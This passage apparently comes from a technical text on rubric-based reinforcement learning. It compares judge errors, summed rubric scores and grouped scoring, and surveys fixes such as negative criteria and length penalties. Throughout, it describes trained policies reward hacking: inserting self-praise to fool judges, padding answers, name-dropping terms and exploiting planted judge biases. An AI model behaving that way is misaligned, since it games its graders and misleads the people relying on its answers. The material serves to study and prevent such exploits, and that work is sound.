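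Grouping criteria also increases the effect of a wrong verdict. If a judge using the two bicarbonate groups overlooks the dose in a perfect answer, the answer loses 15 points instead of 5. When the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, a larger group is more likely to contain a mistake. If its errors were independent, a judge that recognises each satisfied criterion 95 per cent of the time would pass a fully satisfied group of four only 81 per cent of the time, and a group of eight 66 per cent.

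Wrongly accepting a criterion may be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because a policy can learn to cause wrong acceptances. If answer A contained a vague phrase that the judge accepted as a dose, its score would rise from 0.35 to 1.0, whereas under the sum it would rise from 0.78 to 1.0. ProRubric may make this error more likely because the judge gives only one verdict per group. Half-met criteria already misled the judge that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, and a ProRubric paragraph often contains more than two requirements.

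The groups and arrows can be wrong as well. ProRubric's automatic checks confirm that every criterion has exactly one group, but not that the grouping makes medical sense or that the rewritten paragraph is correct. If the model leaves out a criterion and retries fail, the software puts that criterion in the group nearest to it in the list, which may cover an unrelated subject. A developer can check the dependencies by hand for a few criteria that clearly decide whether an answer is safe or useful, but this is much harder for tens of thousands of rubrics with 30 criteria each.

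Some tasks don't need this kind of dependence. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 1 to 2 points below the plain sum. An answer that describes nine of ten research methods is still useful, and the missing one doesn't make the other nine wrong.

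## Is the judge, the rubric or the sum being exploited?

Suppose training raises a policy's score on the bicarbonate rubric while its answers get worse. The judge may be giving credit for a dose that the answers never state. Or the judge may be right about every criterion, but the rubric has no criterion against the policy's new habit, such as burying the dose under three pages of background. Or the rubric may cover everything that matters and the judge may apply it correctly, but the sum lets easy points make up for the missing dose. A developer needs to know which is happening, because the first problem calls for a better judge, the second for more criteria, and the third for a different formula.

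### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees with leading models on about 92 per cent of verdicts. Both runs used RubricHub's rubrics and combined the criteria in a weighted sum. During training, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's had to come from the judges.

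Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met now but had not done so at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,n\,u}{\sum w\,n}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *n* is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and *u* is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 200 points, and all three panel models mark criteria worth 78 of those points as unmet, the rate is 39 per cent.

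| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, the weak judge was giving about two thirds of its new credit for things that no panel model could find in the answers. The policy still made some real progress, as the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. The weak judge's score kept climbing. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that no panel model could confirm again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

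The rate could rise even if the policy stopped finding new exploits, because judges change some verdicts by chance, and these changes make up more of the new credit once a policy stops improving. HealthBench scores are better evidence of a real loss. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

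The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel models scored 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge therefore agrees with the experts about as well as the panel models do, and some of the credit the panel counted as mistaken may have been correct. The weak judge is worse, but by less than its disagreement with the panel suggests.

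The researchers sorted the errors into three types of similar size:

- In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted a half-met criterion, the error described earlier.
- In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer only implied. An example would be crediting the 150 mEq dose to an answer that says to start with a fraction of the deficit.
- In 29 per cent, it matched too loosely, accepting a related claim or just the right topic.

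The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This suggests the policy mostly learned to produce more of what judges already accept by mistake, rather than finding new exploits.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning signal that needs no second judge, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with the rubric and without it. If *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

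$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less likely without the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would when shown the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, nothing in the training score indicated that training should stop early, but the gap levelled off or reversed in the middle of training. Stopping when the gap peaked would have kept nearly all of the panel's best score for policies of all three sizes.

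This signal can be used to detect when training is no longer improving how well the policy follows the rubric, but not whether the rubric is a poor measure of quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias on purpose

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to show that any one of them caused a policy's behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one bias at a time. In their system, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

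$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *r*₍clean₎ is the ordinary grade and *b* is 1 if the feature is present. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can watch the clean grade separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The planted features were certain words, a tone with blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a rigid format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. It never discovered the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because both are rare in those tasks.

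The table gives the step at which exploitation became clear. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench.

| Task and planted bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
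|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The policy scored 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench when trained without a planted bias, compared with 42.8 and 31.7 before training. Every exploited bias lowered the policy's performance. Self-praise lowered it most on both tasks and appeared last, so a developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have missed it.

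Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers, because training then reinforces both together. They have only six runs, but the pattern holds within each task. After discovery, an exploit seems to spread faster if the policy can produce it easily. The only exploit that spread slowly was the required format, which Qwen3-4B produced just 66 per cent of the time when asked directly, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the other features.

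The researchers also had an AI agent, without access to the clean grade, search the training logs for the step where each exploit began. The agent found all six exploits, and its estimates of when they began were off by a total of 120 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step in isolation missed three.

These experiments show that a judge's bias is enough to cause reward hacking when the criteria and the rest of the reward stay the same, but not how much ordinary reward hacking comes from such biases. A bonus of 0.5 for a phrase is probably far larger than any an unmodified judge would give, although the order of discovery was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

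### What the rubric leaves out

Even an accurate judge can only apply the criteria it has. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

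| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy improved only in completeness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

However, the judges who worked without the rubric were not neutral about length, because their instructions told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of mistakes gets a lower rating. A separate analysis suggests that this matters: as the answers to a prompt met more of the criteria for including something, they contained more false claims, but not a larger share. The policy may therefore have become wordier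 rather than less reliable, though more false claims are still bad for a patient. On HealthBench's prompts, where the same policy's answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focus much more on what to include than on what to avoid. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight goes to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and 8.6 per cent goes to avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details. The rest fits neither group. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1 per cent for inclusion and 22.5 per cent for avoidance.

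This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could become misleading or tedious. Training also improved performance on the criteria that carried the most weight. The policy satisfied 42.5 per cent of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6 per cent, while avoidance fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The insulin rubric rewards this exploit by awarding points for recommending a healthcare provider.

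The link between the imbalance and the decline is only correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with more avoidance criteria. In the same runs, the answers became longer and met more inclusion criteria, and judges without a rubric stopped preferring them. The same pattern could appear if the judge favoured long answers for another reason. It could also appear with a better-balanced rubric if the sum let a long list of facts outweigh the avoidance criteria.

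### The same criteria under different formulas

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the sum directly by changing how the verdicts are combined while keeping the criteria the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with Doubao-mini as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, written by practising clinicians and not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

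When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on a summed score replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid a wordy referral that could distract the user from seeking care. The policy trained with ProRubric, which groups criteria and adds failure clauses, replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

The table gives averages over three training runs, out of 100:

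| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. An overall score, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues found slightly better than a sum, recovered a little more. Both methods also produced higher coverage than the sum. An 8-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5 under the sum, but only to 47.6 with an overall score and 45.8 with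 ProRubric.

This is the strongest evidence against the sum, because the prompts, criteria, training judge and training method stayed the same. But the judge's task changed from scoring single criteria to scoring a group of criteria or the whole answer at once. Some of the improvement could therefore come from asking the judge a better question rather than from no longer adding up scores.

#### Edits made before training

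The researchers also looked for incentives in the reward before training any policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time and measured how much the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | Same criteria, overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
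| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, merely naming an item adds 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowers the score only about as much as a paraphrase raises it. A policy can therefore raise its reward by dropping the advice and adding a medical term. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from adding the term, because the other criteria in the group usually remain unmet.

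The needless test exploits a gap in the rubric, since no criterion forbids it. ProRubric deducts 5.8 points for it because its failure clauses prohibit this kind of thing. When the judge gives an overall score instead, it deducts 4.5 points although the rubric has no such clause, so it must be applying its own standard for a good answer. Overall scoring therefore also fills gaps in the rubric, and its better results aren't purely evidence against adding up criterion scores.

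Deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under every formula. An untrained model's answer probably satisfies few complete groups, so the deletion loses little group credit. This weakens the claim that grouping protects the most important criterion.

#### Length, distance from the original model, and weights

The policy trained on the sum wrote about four times as much as the untrained model, so length is an alternative explanation. Halving the maximum response length shortened its answers by 42 per cent but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1, and coverage fell to 30.4. A moderate cut therefore doesn't help, but length may be part of the problem because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

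In a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the policies trained on the sum and those trained with ProRubric the same limit of 2,048 tokens. Judges without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83 per cent of the decided medical pairs and 79 per cent of the decided scientific pairs, so those answers have advantages besides being shorter.

A KL penalty, which is the β penalty introduced earlier for moving away from the original model, also limited the damage:

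| Reward | β | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum | 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric | 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| ProRubric | 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the sum, the penalty restores most of the appropriateness only when it is strong enough to stop most of the learning. ProRubric with the weaker penalty looks more useful, because it keeps about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and loses only 6 points of appropriateness. A developer worried about medical harm might reasonably choose it over ProRubric alone.

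Reweighting the criteria did not improve appropriateness, which was 25.3. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicate criteria, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into small penalties. The result is evidence against fixing a sum by tuning its weights, but the experiment tried only one set. Critical criteria were 13.5 per cent of the total. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have had less than two fifths of the positive weight after tripling, leaving plenty of room for other criteria to make up for failures on them.

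#### A single group and the remaining loss

Most of ProRubric's remaining 17-point loss of appropriateness seems to come from something other than adding up points. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to compensation between them. But the single-group version gives one verdict for the whole rubric, so no criterion can offset another, and its appropriateness was still 36.9, almost exactly the same as with several groups. A single verdict also produces many ties, which weaken learning and probably explain the lower coverage. But weaker learning should, if anything, have kept the policy closer to the untrained model's 54.1.

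#### Weaker results in science

To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Training on the sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points, and using an overall score recovered between 0.5 and 3.2, depending on the run. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. Rewriting the criteria one by one while keeping the sum recovered about 2, so neither rewriting the criteria nor replacing the sum was enough by itself.

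The scientific rubrics, by contrast, have about 7.5 criteria each, many of which require real work, such as deriving a threshold energy. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 test answers. But adding correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points, so the policy could increase its reward by writing more, though not much by listing terms. Since the scientific and medical rubrics differ in length and weighting as well as subject, the experiment can't show which difference matters.

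### How far the explanations conflict

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* claims that the sum is the weak point, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame judges and incomplete rubrics. These explanations would conflict if correcting one fault removed all the harm, but no experiment has shown that.

When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weak judge with the strong one and changed nothing else, the fall in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. More than half of the fall in these runs therefore depended on the judge, although the researchers trained each combination of judge and subject only once.

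*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains an experiment that changes the criteria as well as the formula. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table gives appropriateness:

| Formula | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
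| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The extra criterion added 6 to 8 points under every formula, and replacing the sum added 9 to 11 points with either rubric. The two effects are roughly additive, which suggests that the incomplete rubric and the sum are separate problems. Adding the criterion also directly tests the effect of an incomplete rubric, which the 90.2 and 8.6 per cent figures could not do. However, the test favours the extra criterion, which asks for nearly the same thing as the clinicians' criteria that measure success. The training judge also applied the extra criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had marked it as unmet on the untrained model's answers, and disagreed with 52 per cent of them.

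Even with both changes, appropriateness remained about 10 points below the untrained model's. Part of that remaining loss may come from judge error. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, saw much less harm than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in the same policies:

| Policy | Appropriateness, Doubao-lite | Appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.0 | 54.1 |
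| Sum | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| One overall score | 77.8 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 75.9 | 36.8 |

Replacing the sum repairs nearly all the damage according to Doubao-lite, but less than half according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One plausible reason is that the policies learned to satisfy one family of judges without satisfying others. The share of all the clinicians' positive criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5 per cent on the untrained model's answers to between 44 and 46 per cent after training on the sum. Doubao-lite also measured a gain in coverage of 17.7 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured 5.5.

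Judge errors and summing can also make each other worse. When a judge wrongly credits a vague phrase, a sum always adds to the reward, whereas grouping adds nothing unless the response also meets the other criteria in the group. Some of the benefit of grouping may therefore be protection against judge errors.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade the results on other benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5.

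At each training step, their remedy removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the sum, using the same selection for every answer in a GRPO group. The judge and the text of the rubric stay the same. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only at steps that keep that criterion. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Scores still fell after their peak, so the method slows exploitation without stopping it. Still, the results show that changing how the reward uses a weak judge's verdicts can reduce the damage they do.

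All these comparisons use models as graders. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians is 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians, so it is a reasonable substitute on average. It does worse on complex responses, where the figures are 0.45 and 0.57. The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. When comparing scientific answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the sum to the untrained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 per cent of the pairs it decided. The two graders also disagree about whether ProRubric gives better medical answers than the untrained model.

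No reward in the experiments restored the untrained model's appropriateness, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ProRubric with the strong KL penalty came closest, at 53.6, but that policy had changed very little. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. This doesn't isolate the effect of the sum, because the fine-tuned model copies finished answers instead of searching for whatever the judge will credit. On this evidence, a developer with good example answers should try fine-tuning before spending much effort on the reward formula.

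An experiment that varied all three parts together could settle more. It would train the same policy with a weak or a strong judge, with or without avoidance criteria added to the original rubrics, and with a sum or groups. Running each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 runs. The judge should give separate verdicts, and code should either add them up or apply the rule for groups, so that changing the formula doesn't also change what the judge is asked. Physicians who don't know which policy wrote an answer should grade a sample, and the comparison should include checkpoints equally far from the original model, because ties slow some of the runs.

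The most informative result would be how much grouping helps with each judge. If it helps with the weak judge but hardly at all with the strong one, the apparent compensation is mostly false credit, and developers should spend money on a better judge. If it helps equally with both, the sum itself is a problem.

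## Negative criteria written before training

Developers can forbid some exploits before training because they are easy to predict. For example, a developer who has read a few chatbot answers could guess that a policy trained on the insulin rubric might pad its replies or praise its own work. The developer can write a prohibition as a pitfall in one prompt's rubric, such as one against recommending all 780 mEq of bicarbonate at once, or as a rule added to every rubric in the training set.

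### Pitfalls for one prompt

Gunjal and colleagues tested pitfalls by leaving them out. They trained a policy on each of four versions of o3-mini's HealthBench rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-1k:

| Criteria in the training rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| No importance labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

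Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. Removing the labels raised it by 1.6 points, but this may be chance, since two runs that appear to have had the same setup differed by 1.3. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it by 2.3 points. This also removed the pitfalls, but removing them alone had no effect on the score, so the drop probably comes from losing the important and optional criteria.

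The researchers suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for models to write because the writer has to anticipate the policy's most common or most serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. In this experiment, o3-mini had the question and a good answer to work from, but none of the policy's attempts.

The instructions for writing pitfalls may also be to blame, because they allow pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention", which often repeat a positive criterion. The bicarbonate rubric already gives 4 points for explaining that a partial correction avoids complications, so a pitfall for omitting the risks of overcorrection adds very little. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, forbids negative criteria that mirror positive ones, as well as those written just because an answer lacks something desirable. Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls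 also carried little weight. Their medical training set has about one per rubric, worth −1 or −2, while the positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric total 22 points.

The result therefore shows that these particular pitfalls had little or no effect on one small policy's average score. Better pitfalls might do more. The policy may also have made fewer of the mistakes that the pitfalls describe but done slightly worse elsewhere, leaving the average about the same. Or it may not have trained for long enough, since a prohibition can't help much before the policy finds the exploit. When Wang and colleagues planted a bias towards self-praise, their policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' main runs lasted 300, although steps in the two set-ups aren't equivalent.

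Showing the rubric writer some bad answers reduces the guesswork. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these checklists and, for comparison, on checklists written from the instruction alone.

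| Benchmark for following instructions | Instruction alone | With sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 72.8 | 75.3 |

The sample answers helped on two of the three tests, though the researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise. This supports looking at real failures before writing criteria, whether positive or negative. But answers from untrained models contain ordinary mistakes, and many exploits appear only once training rewards them.

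### Rules for every prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues found one of those exploits in their first experiments. Training on the checklists sometimes led the model to write a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. This exploit works because an overview can mention every item on a checklist without giving the answer.

They responded by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist that the answer must address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information not necessary for addressing the user's instruction", and in a tone that suits the context. This item combines at least two demands, although the researchers otherwise want each item to cover a single aspect of quality.

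The rule has the maximum weight of 100, but it is not a veto. One checklist, for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, has five other items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. The rule adds another 100, which is 19 per cent of the resulting 520 points, so an overview that does well on the other items can still score highly. How much the rule helped is unknown, because all the checklists in the benchmark comparisons included it.

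#### AdvancedIF

He, Li and colleagues (2025) use stricter rules in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, and in early runs it began adding claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving undeserved credit. They then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete answer that doesn't stop mid-sentence.

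Their reward is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so each rule acts as a veto. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of its own plus the two rules. If the reward were the fraction of criteria met, self-praise would lower it by 0.1, but would still raise it overall if it persuaded the judge to credit two more criteria. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer gets 0 whenever the judge notices self-praise. The drawback is that a false alarm also reduces the reward to 0. If the judge wrongly failed each rule 5 per cent of the time, about 10 per cent of otherwise perfect answers would get 0.

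The all-or-nothing reward raised Maverick's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1, while the fractional reward raised it only to 53.6. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The paper reports 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's scores for the three categories average 52.8, so it may have done worse than either reward alone. None of these figures isolates the effect of the two rules.

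He and colleagues write that the rules fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison, illustrated with a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the rules wrote five jokes and stopped. The one trained without them added notes on how each joke met the request, then revised a joke, printed the whole set twice more and began a fourth time. The first answer is clearly better, but it still doesn't follow the instructions, because the teacher wanted about half of the jokes to involve fruit or vegetables and all five do.

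A rule also needs a judge that can apply it. In another example, the user asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. A policy trained with an ordinary Maverick model as the judge wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation marks and rewrote the text several times, all within its answer. The policy trained with a fine-tuned judge didn't do this. The ordinary judge scored 0.515 for agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect, and the fine-tuned judge scored 0.728. If both runs included the two rules, as the method normally does, the rules failed with the ordinary judge.

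Meta's researchers and Viswanathan and colleagues both found exploits in trial runs rather than predicting them, then added rules against those exploits to their rubrics before the main run. This is a sensible use of a trial run, but it is no evidence that developers can foresee exploits just by thinking about them.

#### Other places for a general rule

When tasks are similar, developers can collect a longer list of known failures. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) has 13 yes-or-no indicators of bad behaviour by AI agents, including skipping tests, repeating failed actions and taking risky actions without permission. Language models proposed the indicators after reading real conversations and recorded attempts at coding tasks, and experts merged, split and redefined them. Such a list works because most coding tasks can go wrong in similar ways. Shan and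 Shao point out that fixed principles depend on carrying over from one prompt to another, which is less likely in a dataset that mixes medical advice with jokes.

Developers can also use general rubrics to compare answers. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with a trillion parameters. During training, another instance of the model compared pairs of its answers against three rubrics, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). The core rubric covers the main behaviours the developers wanted, such as clarity and relevance. In a comparison, the judge only has to pick the less cluttered answer, not decide how much clutter is too much. But if both answers break a rule equally badly, the rule can't affect the choice, so comparison doesn't penalise a fault that spreads to every answer.

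A milder option is to tell the judge to ignore a feature instead of penalising it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instructs its judge not to reward length, self-praise, the rubric's vocabulary or the number of searches "by themselves". A long forecast with good evidence therefore keeps its credit. This is safer than a deduction for features that are often legitimate, but it assumes that the judge can ignore them when told to.

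### Penalties for length

Length is the easiest feature to regulate, because code can measure it. One approach is to correct for it after training, in the evaluation. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and its length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Viswanathan and colleagues report both win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

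| Source of the training reward | Ordinary | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Checklists with the universal requirement | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Skywork, a learned preference model | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Judge rating four general qualities | 33.7 | 38.7 |

Controlling for length reduces the checklist gain from 2.7 points to 0.9 and the Skywork gain from 11.3 to 5.3. For the judge that rates four general qualities, the gain rises from 0.2 to 2.5. Such a correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't change what the policy learned.

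The other approach is to put the correction into the reward. The length correction for KMed-31B, which lowers the scores of answers above a threshold of 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones, shows what could happen. With *L* as the number of characters and *r* as the rubric score, the reward would be roughly

$$r' = r - 0.08 \times \frac{L - 2000}{1000}$$

A 300-character paragraph would then lower the score by 2.4 points out of 100. The remark about the base deficit in the bicarbonate rubric earns about 9 points, so including it would still raise the reward. A rambling page that earned nothing would lower the reward, as it should.

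The correction would hardly affect a policy that mentions medical terms without discussing them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one such mention raised the summed reward by 7.3 points on average, and the correction would subtract 0.4 points for a mention of 50 characters.

More seriously, the formula gives a blank reply 16 points for being 2,000 characters under the threshold. If a 3,500-character answer to a hard question earns 25 points from the rubric, the correction lowers its reward to 13, so GRPO would favour the blank reply. Penalising only the characters above the threshold fixes this. The threshold still has to suit the prompt, since 2,000 characters is plenty for answering a worried parent but far too little for a research report.

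### Wording a prohibition

Shan and Shao note that the wording and format of a rubric can change a judge's scores. Negative criteria are especially error-prone because the judge has to track both whether a behaviour is present and whether it is good. Gunjal and colleagues' two published examples, each worth −1, are worded in opposite ways. The bicarbonate pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks", which describes a bad answer. In the other, about the solubility of boric acid, the answer "must not" make a certain mistaken assumption, which describes a good answer. Code that deducts a point whenever the judge marks a pitfall as met would correctly penalise the bad answer in the first case but wrongly penalise the good answer in the second. Deducting a point when the pitfall is not met would fix the second case but get the first wrong.

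The remedy is to describe the fault itself, so that "met" always means the fault is present. If the formula needs a "yes" for good answers, code can reverse the verdict, which is more reliable than asking the judge to interpret a double negative. The same applies to graded verdicts. *Before the Rollout Ends* requires a score of 5 on a negative criterion to mean a severe fault.

A vague prohibition may have no effect on training. A judge could find "unnecessary detail" in almost any answer, and an equal penalty on every answer in a GRPO group cancels out. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which revises rubrics for AI agents, replaces criteria that apply to nearly every run with more specific ones. Each new criterion must describe observable behaviour, and its writer must check it against successful runs. If the judge would mark those as violations too, the criterion does not distinguish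 them from failed runs.

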